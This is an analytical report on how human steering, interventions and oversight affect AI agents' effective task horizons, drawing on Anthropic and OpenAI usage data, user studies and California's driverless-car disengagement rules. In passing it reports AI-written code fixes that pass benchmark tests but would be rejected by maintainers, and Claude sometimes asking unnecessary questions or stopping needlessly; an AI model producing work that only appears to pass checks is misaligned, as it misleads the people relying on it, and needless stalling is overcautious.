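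At the time horizon, half of the system's attempts fail, so steering helps if the person rescues a larger share of failures than the share of successes they spoil. With help from the person described in the table, the system succeeds 50% of the time on tasks it completes alone only 20% of the time. If its success rate falls with task length as gradually as GPT-5's, those tasks are about 5.5 times as long as its solo horizon, so a 2-hour horizon becomes 11 hours. To extend it from 2 hours to 19, the person would have to rescue about 44% of failures.

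This requirement is much easier to meet than the one in the checkpoint example, where the reviewer had to catch at least 89%, because this formula assumes the person rescues the same share of failures at every task length. That assumption is probably too generous. Someone who can fix 40% of failed two-hour jobs won't fix 40% of failed hundred-hour jobs without putting in far more time. If a person could rescue half of the failures at every length, assisted success would never fall below 50% and there would be no horizon to report. A very long effective task horizon may partly reflect users who keep putting in more work until the task is done.

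How many of a system's failures a person corrects depends first on what they know that the system doesn't. One participant in a small user study of Magentic-UI watched it look up aquarium prices assuming that the participant didn't live in Washington state. Correcting that takes no skill, because the participant knows where they live. Clients on Upwork and users with vague software requests are in a similar position. The Oxford participants were given the scenario's symptoms, but to know which ones mattered and which diagnosis to believe, they needed the same expertise they were relying on the model for.

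The person also has to notice that something is wrong and decide to intervene. One of the 12 participants in the Magentic-UI study read all the code and screenshots, while another only glanced at the results as they appeared. One saw that the agent had found five of six recipes and decided that was good enough. Another realised that the aquarium prices came from an unofficial site and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." People don't always intervene when they see an error, and sometimes this is reasonable because the fix may not be worth the trouble.

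Other errors are hard to see without expert knowledge. METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. A user who checks only whether the tests pass would approve all of these fixes, but a maintainer would catch many of the problems, so the same agent would get very different help from each.

Better displays may not make people's oversight more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied how people check Magentic-UI's work, starting with 12 employees of a large technology firm and tasks that sometimes caused errors. A redesigned record of the agent's steps helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. Users who become more confident without becoming more accurate will probably check less.

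A human correction helps only if it changes what the system does. In the Magentic-UI study, several participants edited the plan, but the agent carried on as before. A log would record each edit as an intervention even though it did not help. Participants also asked for a way to return to an earlier step, change it and rerun the task from there. This would get around the problem Laban and colleagues found, where a model keeps building on its own wrong answer. Chat users can already do much the same by copying all their requirements into a new conversation.

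### How closely simulated users match people

Simulated users are popular because they cost little and can repeat the same test thousands of times. Bean and colleagues checked how well they stand in for people by replacing their human participants with language models. The simulated patients identified a relevant condition about 60% of the time, much more often than the human participants, so an evaluator who relied on them would have missed most of the trouble real people had. Their results also only weakly predicted which models would work well with real people.

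More encouragingly, the simulated participants in *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (2025) reproduced the main patterns from ten published studies of how people interact with assistants, including when people want an assistant to interrupt and how much control they want. However, the ten studies were already public, so the language model behind the participants may have been trained on some of the findings.

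The two results may be compatible even without that worry, because they measure different things. A language model can plausibly report that people dislike interruptions, because its training data contains many such complaints. It is much worse at reproducing the failures of a tired or confused person. It describes symptoms clearly, reads every line of a long answer and doesn't lose track of a window with an unanswered question.

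Some simulations also leave out useful behaviour. The simulated user in the Magentic-UI test couldn't step in unprompted once the agent was running, so it couldn't interrupt to stop a mistake, such as booking the wrong weekend, or disrupt a run that was going well. The simulated user in Laban's experiment revealed facts in pieces but never summed up the conversation so far, which an experienced chat user might do. It also knew the complete instruction from the start, whereas real people often discover what they want when they see a draft they don't like.

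A simulated user is probably good enough for a first comparison between two interfaces or two ways of asking questions. It is a poor basis for estimating how long a task a model can finish with human help, because that depends on the share of failures that people rescue and the share of good work they spoil, the two quantities a simulation is most likely to get wrong. Running even a few dozen of the same tasks with real people would show how large the error is.

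### Testing each model with and without a human

Some people have proposed doing this routinely. "Cyborg evals" would give a set of tasks to people working with AI and repeat the test for each new model. Yi and colleagues cite a similar proposal by Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) for "centaur evaluations", named after the human-computer teams in chess. The general idea covers several experiments that answer different questions:

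| Comparison | What it measures | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person alone and a person with the latest model | The total benefit of AI to the person | Few engineers still want to work without AI |
| A person with the old model and a person with the new one | The benefit of the new model | Developers may have trained the new model on just these kinds of task |
| A person with a model and the model alone | What the person adds | The answer depends heavily on who the person is |
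| A novice with a model and an expert with the same model | How much human skill still matters | Making sure the novice gets no other help |

METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 makes the second comparison. It avoids the problem that spoiled METR's developer trial, because nobody has to give up AI. The first comparison is getting harder every year, and this also affects ordinary time horizons. An engineer who has grown used to AI may take longer to do a task without it than they would have in 2024. If evaluators time such people on new tasks, the human times will be longer and the AI systems' horizons will look longer than they should.

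The third comparison is the most useful for explaining a gap like the one between 2 and 19 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same model would attempt the same tasks with and without a person, so neither the choice of tasks nor the choice of imagined human could account for the difference in performance. Proponents call this difference the "cyborg gap". In chess, teams of humans and computers still beat computers alone for a few years after computers overtook the best humans. People dispute whether the teams kept an advantage after about 2010, but they have had none since 2017.

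Chess is a hopeful case for measurement, but it may be misleading. Every game has a clear result and the goal never changes, so a human partner has no private information about what counts as winning. In most real work, the client does have such information. Even a system that writes better software than any engineer can't know which of two features a customer would prefer unless somebody tells it. For such tasks, the gap between performance with and without human steering might persist indefinitely.

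The lack of data on AI working with people also limits other measurements. The Decoder reports that METR's recent study of when AI agents become more expensive than humans covers only AI working alone, and that its curve for people and AI together is hypothetical. Cyborg evals could provide a measured curve.

Experiments with people needn't be very expensive. Proponents estimate about $10,000 per model for 50 tasks that each take an assisted engineer an hour. METR (2026) estimates that the laboratory trial with novices cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of leading biology benchmarks such as LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model once the participants are in place is fairly cheap.

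The cheap version would give only rough answers. With 50 tasks in each condition and success rates near one half, the difference between the conditions has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. A gap would have to be around 20 points to stand out clearly from chance, even before allowing for differences between people. Using the same 50 tasks in both conditions makes the comparison more precise. But the same engineer can't do a task twice, because they would remember the solution, so each model needs either new people or new tasks.

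People also need time to learn what a new model is good at. METR lists teaching novices to get the best out of new models as an unsolved problem in these trials. A test run the week a model is released might therefore show a smaller benefit than the same people would get a month later, and the difference would look like a weakness of the model.

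## Usage records from chat, API and coding agents

AI companies have records of millions of real tasks, many done with human steering and many without. These records cover far more people and kinds of work than any experiment could. But people chose the tasks themselves, and the company usually can't tell whether the result was useful to them. The effective task horizons of 3.5 hours in the API and 19 hours in chat come from records like these.

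### How Anthropic got 3.5 and 19 hours

Anthropic (2026) published both estimates in the January edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. It sampled about a million conversations from its chat product, Claude.ai, and about a million records from its API, all from one week in November 2025. The calculation had four steps:

1. Claude read each transcript and judged whether the task had succeeded.
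2. Claude estimated how long a competent professional would have needed without AI.
3. Anthropic grouped the transcripts by occupational task, using O*NET, a US government list of what people do in each job. It then averaged the success rate and the human time for each task. The most common task was modifying software to correct errors.
4. It fitted a straight line to those averages for each product and read off the human time at which the line reaches 50% success.

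In the API, the success rate fell from about 60% on tasks of under an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more, and the trend line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. In chat, success fell more slowly, and the line was still above 50% at the longest tasks in the data. Anthropic extended the line until it reached 50% at about 19 hours, so the chat figure, unlike the API figure, is a projection beyond the data.

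Anthropic drew both samples from Claude traffic in general and then compared the results with METR's 2-hour figure for Sonnet 4.5. Only the 2 hours is specific to Sonnet 4.5. The 3.5 and 19 hours describe whatever mix of Claude models people were using that week, and the mix may have differed between the two products. Other differences show up in the averages:

| | Chat | API |
| --- | --- | --- |
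| Success rate, as judged by Claude | 67% | 49% |
| Average human time without AI | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Average time with Claude | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Share of use that is for work | 46% | 74% |
| Requests with minimal back-and-forth | 32% | 64% |
| Computer and mathematical tasks | 36% | 52% |

Chat users brought longer tasks than API users and still succeeded more often. The average API record was a 1.7-hour task with a 49% success rate, but Anthropic's line of success rate against task length is above 50% at 1.7 hours. Presumably the line gives an O*NET task with few records as much weight as one with many. A line that weighted every record equally would pass through the average record, so it would put the API horizon, the task length at which the success rate is 50%, below 1.7 hours.

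### How fragile the 19 hours is

The chat line is so flat that a small error in the success rate moves the crossing point a long way. Suppose the line is straight in hours and passes through the average conversation, at 3.1 hours and 67%. To reach 50% at 19 hours, it has to fall by about 1.1 percentage points per extra hour. The API line falls by about 3.3. If Claude judges chat conversations too generously by the same amount at every length, the horizon shrinks quickly:

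| Claude overrates chat success by | Chat horizon |
| --- | --- |
| 0 points | 19 hours |
| 5 points | 14 hours |
| 10 points | 10 hours |
| 15 points | 5 hours |

This reconstruction is rough because the chat average may lie off its line, as the API average does. Still, a 5-point error lowers the chat horizon by almost 5 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for the API.

An error of that size is quite possible. Anthropic compared Claude's judgements with a human researcher's on a small set of chats, and checked the API version on internal and synthetic data. It calls the measures directionally accurate and warns against treating any of them as exact. Claude also has different evidence in the two settings. A chat may end with the user saying "thanks, that works", which counts as a sign of success even if the work later turns out to be wrong. An API record is one prompt and one response, so it can't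 include the user's reaction to that response.

The straight line is another source of error, probably in the opposite direction. At 3.3 points per hour, API success would reach zero at about 18.5 hours, which is implausible as a hard limit. METR's logistic curve flattens out on long tasks, and if chat success does too, the true crossing is later than 19 hours.

Averaging by occupational task also hides differences between jobs within each task. As Anthropic points out, a debugging task could mean fixing one small error or reworking a whole codebase. If half the conversations under one heading are 30-minute jobs with 80% success and the other half are 7.5-hour jobs with 40% success, the heading appears as a 4-hour task with 60% success, even though none of the jobs was 4 hours long. The line then compares kinds of work and shows little about how success changes when one kind of job gets longer.

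### Whether steering explains the gap

Anthropic suggests that a conversation effectively breaks a complex task into smaller steps and lets users correct course after each one. The size of the gap is compatible with this. If the tasks were the same and users never spoiled good work, users would have to correct 35% of the failures to raise the success rate from 49% to 67%. On the two lines, they would have to correct about 25% of failures on half-hour tasks and 36% on five-hour tasks. That increase is plausible, since people probably put more effort into larger tasks.

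But splitting a task also changes what Anthropic counts. Say someone has Claude write a training manual in five sections, each of which would take a person an hour. In chat, this is one conversation that counts as five hours of human work. Through the API, the same five requests are not linked, so they become five one-hour records. Claude does the same work either way, but only the chat data gains a five-hour success. Some of the 19 hours may therefore come from adding together smaller tasks within a conversation.

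The API records have the opposite problem because some come from the middle of longer sessions. A later edition of the Index explains that Claude Code splits coding work into smaller API calls, which Anthropic's system labels as separate tasks (Anthropic, 2026). A call that only opens a file might therefore look like an unfinished job. METR's 2-hour figure comes from complete runs with many actions. The API figure is thus a poor proxy for a model working alone, and it may be too low.

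OpenAI's records suggest that people using coding agents correct the agent's work more than they split tasks into steps. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed requests to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. The first request in a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for work that would take a person over an hour. Users seem to hand over the biggest piece first and then ask for narrower changes. If they mostly split long tasks into equal steps, we would expect the first and fourth requests to be similar in size. Chat users may behave differently.

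Users' choice of tasks is a serious alternative explanation, as Anthropic acknowledges. People avoid requests they expect to fail. If they are more selective about longer tasks, which take more effort to set up, success will fall slowly with length even if nobody corrects the AI. API customers are selective too, but they choose tasks they can automate, while chat users choose tasks that benefit from discussion. Anthropic adds that a better model might not raise these figures, because users may bring it harder versions of the same tasks.

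The broad mix of subjects explains only a small part of the 18-point gap in success rates between chat and the API. In chat, Claude judged that it had succeeded on 78% of requests for help with personal life and 61% of software development requests, a difference of 17 points. Computing work's share of requests is 16 percentage points higher in the API than in chat. If all of that additional work replaced personal requests, it would lower the API's success rate by about 3 points. The mix could still affect the slope, for example if the long tasks in chat are mostly teaching materials and the long tasks in the API are mostly code.

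Each of these causes would need its own test:

| Possible cause | How to isolate it |
| --- | --- |
| Users correct mistakes | Give the same model the first message of each chat with no follow-up, and grade both results in the same way |
| Conversations add up several requests | Link API calls into whole jobs, or score chats one request at a time |
| Users choose promising tasks | Assign tasks at random, including ones that users considered and dropped |
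| The subjects differ | Compare chat and API on the same kind of task at the same length |
| Claude grades generously | Have experts grade a sample without knowing which product it came from |
| The line is the wrong shape | Collect enough conversations about tasks of 10 to 30 hours |

The first test is probably the most useful. However, people write vague first messages in chat because they know they can add to them later, so the model would do worse without follow-ups than it would with a properly written request. A second version of the test could add every fact the user supplied later but leave out their reactions to drafts. The difference between the two versions would show how much of the benefit of follow-ups comes from information the user could have given at the start.

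### How long agents work between human inputs

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long each Claude Code turn lasts, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

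It then fell slightly, to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suggests this happened because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

These very long turns are rare. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a typical Claude Code session has about four turns, so an average user would see a turn this long about once in every 250 sessions.

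A long turn doesn't imply a long time horizon, because time horizons are measured by how long tasks take humans. A model that spends 45 minutes rerunning a failing test has a longer turn than one that finishes the same job in 20 minutes. Anthropic found that 17% of the interruptions it analysed happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Generation speed also directly affects how long a turn lasts. Anthropic sells a faster version of Claude Opus 4.6 that produces text 2.5 times as quickly. A 45-minute turn spent entirely on writing text would take the faster version 18 minutes. Anthropic mentions METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5 alongside its own figure of 42 minutes, but says in a footnote that it doesn't try to draw conclusions by comparing the two metrics.

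OpenAI's running times are larger because they add up all the work agents do for one person in a day. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. For employees at the 99th percentile, the recent daily average was about 71 hours, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock. This total measures how much work people hand over in parallel, but it doesn't measure how long any single task took.

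The same paper reports a measure closer to a time horizon. OpenAI used a small model, GPT-5-mini, to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request in a sample of individual users who had allowed OpenAI to train on their data. The share of these users who sent at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. The share who sent at least one request estimated to take an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

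These numbers measure what people asked Codex to do, and it may have failed at much of it. They would also rise if people used Codex more, because someone who sends 200 requests in a month is more likely to include a big one than someone who sends 20. The time estimates are also rough. On 1,000 competitive programming problems, they had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers. This suggests the estimates distinguish long problems from short ones fairly well, but the correlation would be the same if every estimate were doubled. Still, a twelvefold rise would be surprising even over eight months of ordinary growth, and this one took five months, so people are almost certainly trying larger tasks.

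### Approvals, interruptions and the design of the product

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share rises to over 40%. Interruptions also rise, from about 5% of turns among fairly new users to about 9% among experienced ones.

These trends are compatible because someone who approves every command can refuse a bad one and rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who has turned approvals off has to interrupt to stop it. Anthropic interprets the higher interruption rate as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the work. This seems partly right, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic notes, and their turns may contain more actions. If each turn contained twice as many actions, a rise from 5% to 9% of turns interrupted would mean slightly fewer interruptions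 per action.

The product's design affects all of these numbers. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, so the rise in automatic approval may partly reflect how long people take to change a setting. If Anthropic made automatic approval the default, new users would look more trusting even though the model had not changed.

Claude's own questions also end turns. It stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons in a sample of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions:

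| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostics or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
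| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Some of these stops result from deliberate choices by Anthropic, which trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the model proposes a plan and waits for the user's approval before changing any files. Someone who uses it for every task will have more stops and shorter turns. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, so the number of questions doesn't measure how well the model recognises its own limits.

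The clearest evidence of the product's influence comes from the June edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had a classifier rate, from 1 to 5, how much decision-making people left to Claude. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's product for office tasks. About a third of the difference arose because people make different things with the products, and the rest because they delegate more in Claude Code on the same kinds of task. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces a blog post has one human prompt.

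Claude Code users choose the most capable models much more often, but the gap was still 0.26 points among conversations with Sonnet models, so model choice doesn't explain the whole difference. Anthropic didn't assign people to products at random, and Claude Code users may be more inclined to delegate in the first place. Even so, the number of human inputs is hard to treat as a property of the model when similar blog posts can take 13 rounds or one.

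Human involvement is harder to see in API work. In the February study, Claude classified 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex as having some human involvement. Anthropic considers both figures upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected a human who wasn't there. For example, if a system was sorting customer messages, Claude might have mistaken one of them for an instruction. On the other hand, an API customer's staff may review the finished work where Anthropic can't see it.

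### What experience and expertise add

More experienced chat users succeed more often. In a February 2026 sample, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than everyone else. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined tasks, and about 4 after further controls such as model, country and type of use.

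The line behind the 19-hour estimate is so flat that 4 points corresponds to nearly 4 hours. A sample with more newcomers could therefore give a noticeably shorter horizon for the same model. The comparison doesn't prove that practice makes people better at using Claude, because early users may have been more skilled to begin with, and those who got poor results may have left before February.

Longer-standing chat users also went back and forth with Claude more and delegated less, which looks like the opposite of what happens in Claude Code. Perhaps people learn to use the controls each product gives them, which in chat means sending another message and in Claude Code includes letting the agent run and stepping in when it goes wrong. The studies also measure experience differently, using months since sign-up for chat and number of sessions for Claude Code.

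Knowledge of the subject appears to matter more than time spent using the product. The June study of expertise covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic had Claude rate how much each user seemed to know about the task. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow.

| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
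| --- | --- | --- |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success after the session ran into trouble | 4% | 15% for experts |
| Failed with no code written, after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

The rates are adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the subject, the month and whether the user works in software. Verified success requires a concrete sign, such as passing tests, saved changes to the project or the user's confirmation. Most of the benefit comes from moving beyond the novice level, and deep expertise adds only a little more.

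The outcomes of sessions that ran into trouble are the closest measure in these records of the share of failures that people rescue. Experts turned almost four times as many of these sessions into verified successes as novices did. A novice and an expert could therefore get very different effective task horizons from the same agent, even if they sent the same number of messages.

Some of the difference may come from the ratings, because Claude judged expertise and success from the same transcript. It judged expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. A user who gives a wrong instruction and needs correcting will look like a novice, and the session will probably also go worse. Experts may also be more likely to run tests or save their changes, which makes success easier to verify. This can't be the whole explanation, because the looser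 measure of partial success also shows a gap.

Experts also get more work out of each message. A novice's prompt typically leads to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert's. Most of this difference seems to reflect the tasks experts bring. After controls for the type and value of the task, the model and the user's occupation, each of the four steps from novice to expert adds about 9% more actions. That compounds to about 41%, compared with a raw difference of 140%.

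On average, people make about 70% of the planning decisions in a session, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. A user who makes planning decisions during a session is steering, even if they never correct the code.

### Whether people hold the models back

Anthropic concludes from the Claude Code data that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could work more autonomously than they do in practice. It gives two main reasons. The longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, which suggests that existing models had unused capacity. And between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

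Neither is strong evidence. Growth could look smooth because people switched to new models gradually, because the product improved a little every day, or because Anthropic plotted a seven-day average. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 were also released between August and December. If better models needed less help, that shows that ability grew, not that existing ability had gone unused. The internal intervention figure is an average over all sessions, but the internal success rate covers only the hardest tasks, so we don't know whether those tasks needed less help.

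METR's long horizons don't settle the matter either, because they are for a 50% chance of success, and few people would leave an agent alone with work that fails half the time. If a user wants 95%, Ord's model with a constant failure rate gives a horizon that is ln 0.95 / ln 0.5 = 7.4% of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, that is about 21 minutes of human work. With a success curve as gradual as GPT-5's, it is about 8 minutes. The agent would finish either amount of work in a few minutes, so a careful user has good reason to check in every few minutes.

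A more capable agent would still have to stop sometimes, because it can't guess a password or a decision that the user hasn't made yet. About a quarter of Claude's stops were to clarify a request or get access, and another 35% were to offer the user a choice. The agent could often make that choice itself, but the user might not like the result.

The better evidence for an overhang is that people give similar models very different amounts of freedom. One example is the gap between chat and Claude Code. Another is Codex, which Johnston and colleagues found people use very differently inside and outside OpenAI. In one week in June 2026, 67.4% of users in other organisations never had two agents working at once, compared with 10.7% of users at OpenAI. Nearly 29% of users at OpenAI had five or more running at once at some point that week. Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended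 only on what the model can do, it would look similar wherever the same model is available. They attribute the differences to factors such as access to files, managers' expectations, workers' skills and ways of reviewing the output.

Many people could therefore probably delegate more than they do. But OpenAI's staff have unlimited use, a lot of informal training, and work that is often close to the systems they are building. An accountant who copied their habits might get worse results. The records also don't show whether the people who delegated most were right to do so.

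In Anthropic's June survey, about 9,700 Claude users estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely by itself. Their estimates were consistently higher than the share of tasks in their occupations that Anthropic had seen people do with Claude. This gap would fit an overhang, but the survey mostly reached frequent users, and nobody does every task in their occupation. People with at least 15 years' experience put the share about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work, often because they thought AI lacked judgement and knowledge of the situation.

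By the autumn of 2026, people's attention seemed to be the limit at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Letting each agent run for longer therefore adds to the work people have to read, unless they can trust it without reading it.

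An AI company could test for an overhang directly. On low-risk projects, it could turn on automatic approval for a random group of users, leave the default in place for the rest, and compare how much of each group's work people were still using a month later. If the group with automatic approval did just as well, the manual approvals were mostly wasted effort, but if it did worse, at least some of the caution was justified.

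## How driverless cars and field robots count interventions

AI companies decide for themselves what to publish about how often people step in to help their agents, but from 2014 until April 2026, California required companies testing driverless cars to report disengagements. These are roughly the times when a fault or a danger made the car or a person switch off the self-driving mode. California dropped the measure for reasons that also apply to counting interventions in AI agents' work.

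### What a disengagement report contained

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* counted a disengagement in a car with a test driver when the self-driving mode went off because of a detected failure in the technology, or when safe driving required the test driver to take over immediately. In a car with no driver, it counted any shutdown of the self-driving mode that safety required. A test driver taking the wheel to park for lunch therefore did not count.

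The company had to record the type of road, whether the car had a driver, and who started the disengagement (the car, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger). It also had to describe the cause in plain language and list each car's self-driving miles for every month. These records give the number of miles driven per disengagement. The totals below are for the year to November 2025 and come from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a summary of the state's data by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog.

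| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Range allowing for chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 17,000–22,000 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 39,000–99,000 |

The last column gives a 95% interval, assuming disengagements happen independently. The two intervals don't overlap, so chance is very unlikely to explain why Zoox's figure is three times Waymo's.

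A third company, Nuro, averaged 646 miles between disengagements, and Consumer Watchdog claimed in its headline that Nuro could not go 700 miles without human intervention. That misreads an average as a limit. If disengagements happen at a constant rate, about a third of 700-mile stretches have none (e^(−700/646) ≈ 0.34). Under the same assumption, as in Ord's half-life model, a car has an even chance of covering ln 2, or 0.69, times the average distance without a disengagement. That distance is about 450 miles for Nuro, 13,300 for Waymo and 42,100 for Zoox.

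### Why the rates were not comparable

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) never endorsed this kind of ranking. Its *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) describes the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies."

The biggest problem is probably which miles count. Companies reported only the miles they drove under testing permits, not those under the deployment permits they need to run a public service. By February 2026, Waymo's cars were driving over four million miles a week across the US, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That weekly total is more than its California test miles for all of 2025.

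Excluding public-service miles can make a company look worse as it improves. Suppose a company's test cars have 10 disengagements over 900,000 miles on easy roads and 20 over 100,000 miles on hard roads, an average of about 33,000 miles per disengagement. If the company then gets permission to run a public service on the easy roads, only the hard-road miles stay in its report, and the average drops to 5,000 although the car hasn't changed. Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Consumer Watchdog treats the drop as a sign of poor technology, but a move to harder roads could also explain it.

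Companies also test for different purposes. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* noted that, in the early reports, only Waymo and Cruise (then General Motors' driverless-car company) had large, general-purpose testing programmes. GovTech reported that Waymo objected to the 2020 figures because its tests covered different vehicles, software, surroundings and goals.

The definition of a disengagement also left someone at the company to judge whether safety required a takeover. Brad Templeton, who writes the blog 4brad, guessed in *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* that companies with more than about 2,000 miles per disengagement were trying to report only the disengagements that safety required, while the others may have reported more. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules describes the old rule much more broadly than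 the rule's own text does, as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones.

We also can't tell from a disengagement what would have happened without it. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told IEEE Spectrum that he would want to know whether Waymo's cars could have handled some disengagements themselves by pulling over. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020), Waymo used simulation to see which disengagements would have ended in a collision if the test driver had done nothing. Over about 6.1 million miles, it counted 18 real collisions or contacts and 29 simulated ones. The simulated ones depend on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted, but they are much closer to what a safety regulator needs than a raw count of takeovers.

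### What California requires now

The new rules took effect on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out different reports for each type of permit:

| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Public deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miles driven | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Collisions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hard braking | Yes | Yes | No |
| System failures that made a person take over | Yes | No | Only where someone must be ready to take over |
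| Immobilised vehicles | No | Yes | Yes |

Since July, companies also have to pass on notices from police officers who see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law.

A system failure is a malfunction that stops the car from driving reliably. The DMV wanted data on performance problems rather than cautious safety practices. Counting system failures removes a bad incentive, because under the old measure a company that told its test drivers to take over early could look worse than one that told them to wait. But somebody still has to decide whether a car that misjudged a cyclist was malfunctioning. Identifying hard braking requires less judgement. In the DMV's February description, it means slowing by at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more.

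None of these regular reports includes a count of how often people remotely advise driverless cars. Companies do have to tell the state how they assign requests for advice and decide how many staff they need.

### Help for a car with nobody inside

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the new rules, distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. A remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a revised goal so it can continue a trip, but the car drives itself.

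Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about this work in February 2026. Waymo's reply to Markey describes the usual sequence:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed.
2. Software matches the request with an available worker who has the right training.
3. The car keeps driving and looking for an answer. In most cases it finds one before the worker replies.
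4. Otherwise, the worker answers the question or suggests a path, usually within seconds of the request.
5. The car follows the advice or rejects it, and the worker waits for a request from another car.

In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Other companies give their staff different powers. May Mobility's assistants can approve a car's proposal for a manoeuvre outside its normal behaviour, and Tesla's assistants can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

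Cruise has disclosed the most about how often humans intervene. In November 2023, a month after one of its cars injured a pedestrian and the company stopped its driverless service, *The New York Times* reported that staff frequently intervened. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied that its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* reports that the company also said a remote assistance session began every four to five miles and that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

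These numbers are roughly consistent. If the cars averaged 12 mph in city traffic, a session would begin every 20 to 25 minutes and last about 25 to 60 seconds. An assistant with 15 to 20 cars would have a session open 30 to 80% of the time. The real workload was lower, because the cars resolved many sessions before anyone looked at them, according to Vogt's full comment in Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*. Vogt also said that Cruise deliberately overstaffed to handle bursts of requests.

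Cruise reported one disengagement per 28,520 miles for 2020, according to The Robot Report. That distance is about 6,000 times the four to five miles between its cars' requests for advice. The figures are three years apart, but most of the difference must come from what they count. The 2020 figure covers safety-related takeovers during tests, while the other includes every request, even those that nobody had to answer.

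Waymo has published how many remote assistants it has on duty, but not how often they assist its cars. In February 2026 it had about 70 on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Waymo's figure includes parked cars, while Cruise's ratio of one for every 15 to 20 counts only cars on the road, so it is fairer to compare miles per assistant. Waymo's cars drove four million miles a week, which is about 24,000 an hour, or 340 for each assistant on duty. At 12 mph, Cruise's cars would have covered 180 to 240 miles an hour per assistant. Waymo may therefore cover less than twice as many miles per assistant as Cruise did, although it has more than twice as many cars per assistant.

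The frequency of requests can't be worked out from the staffing ratio either. If each request took 30 seconds of an assistant's time, 70 people working without a pause could answer one for every 2.8 miles driven. They could also be answering one every 100 miles and waiting most of the time. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen materially and that the raw number isn't material to understanding how well its cars drive.

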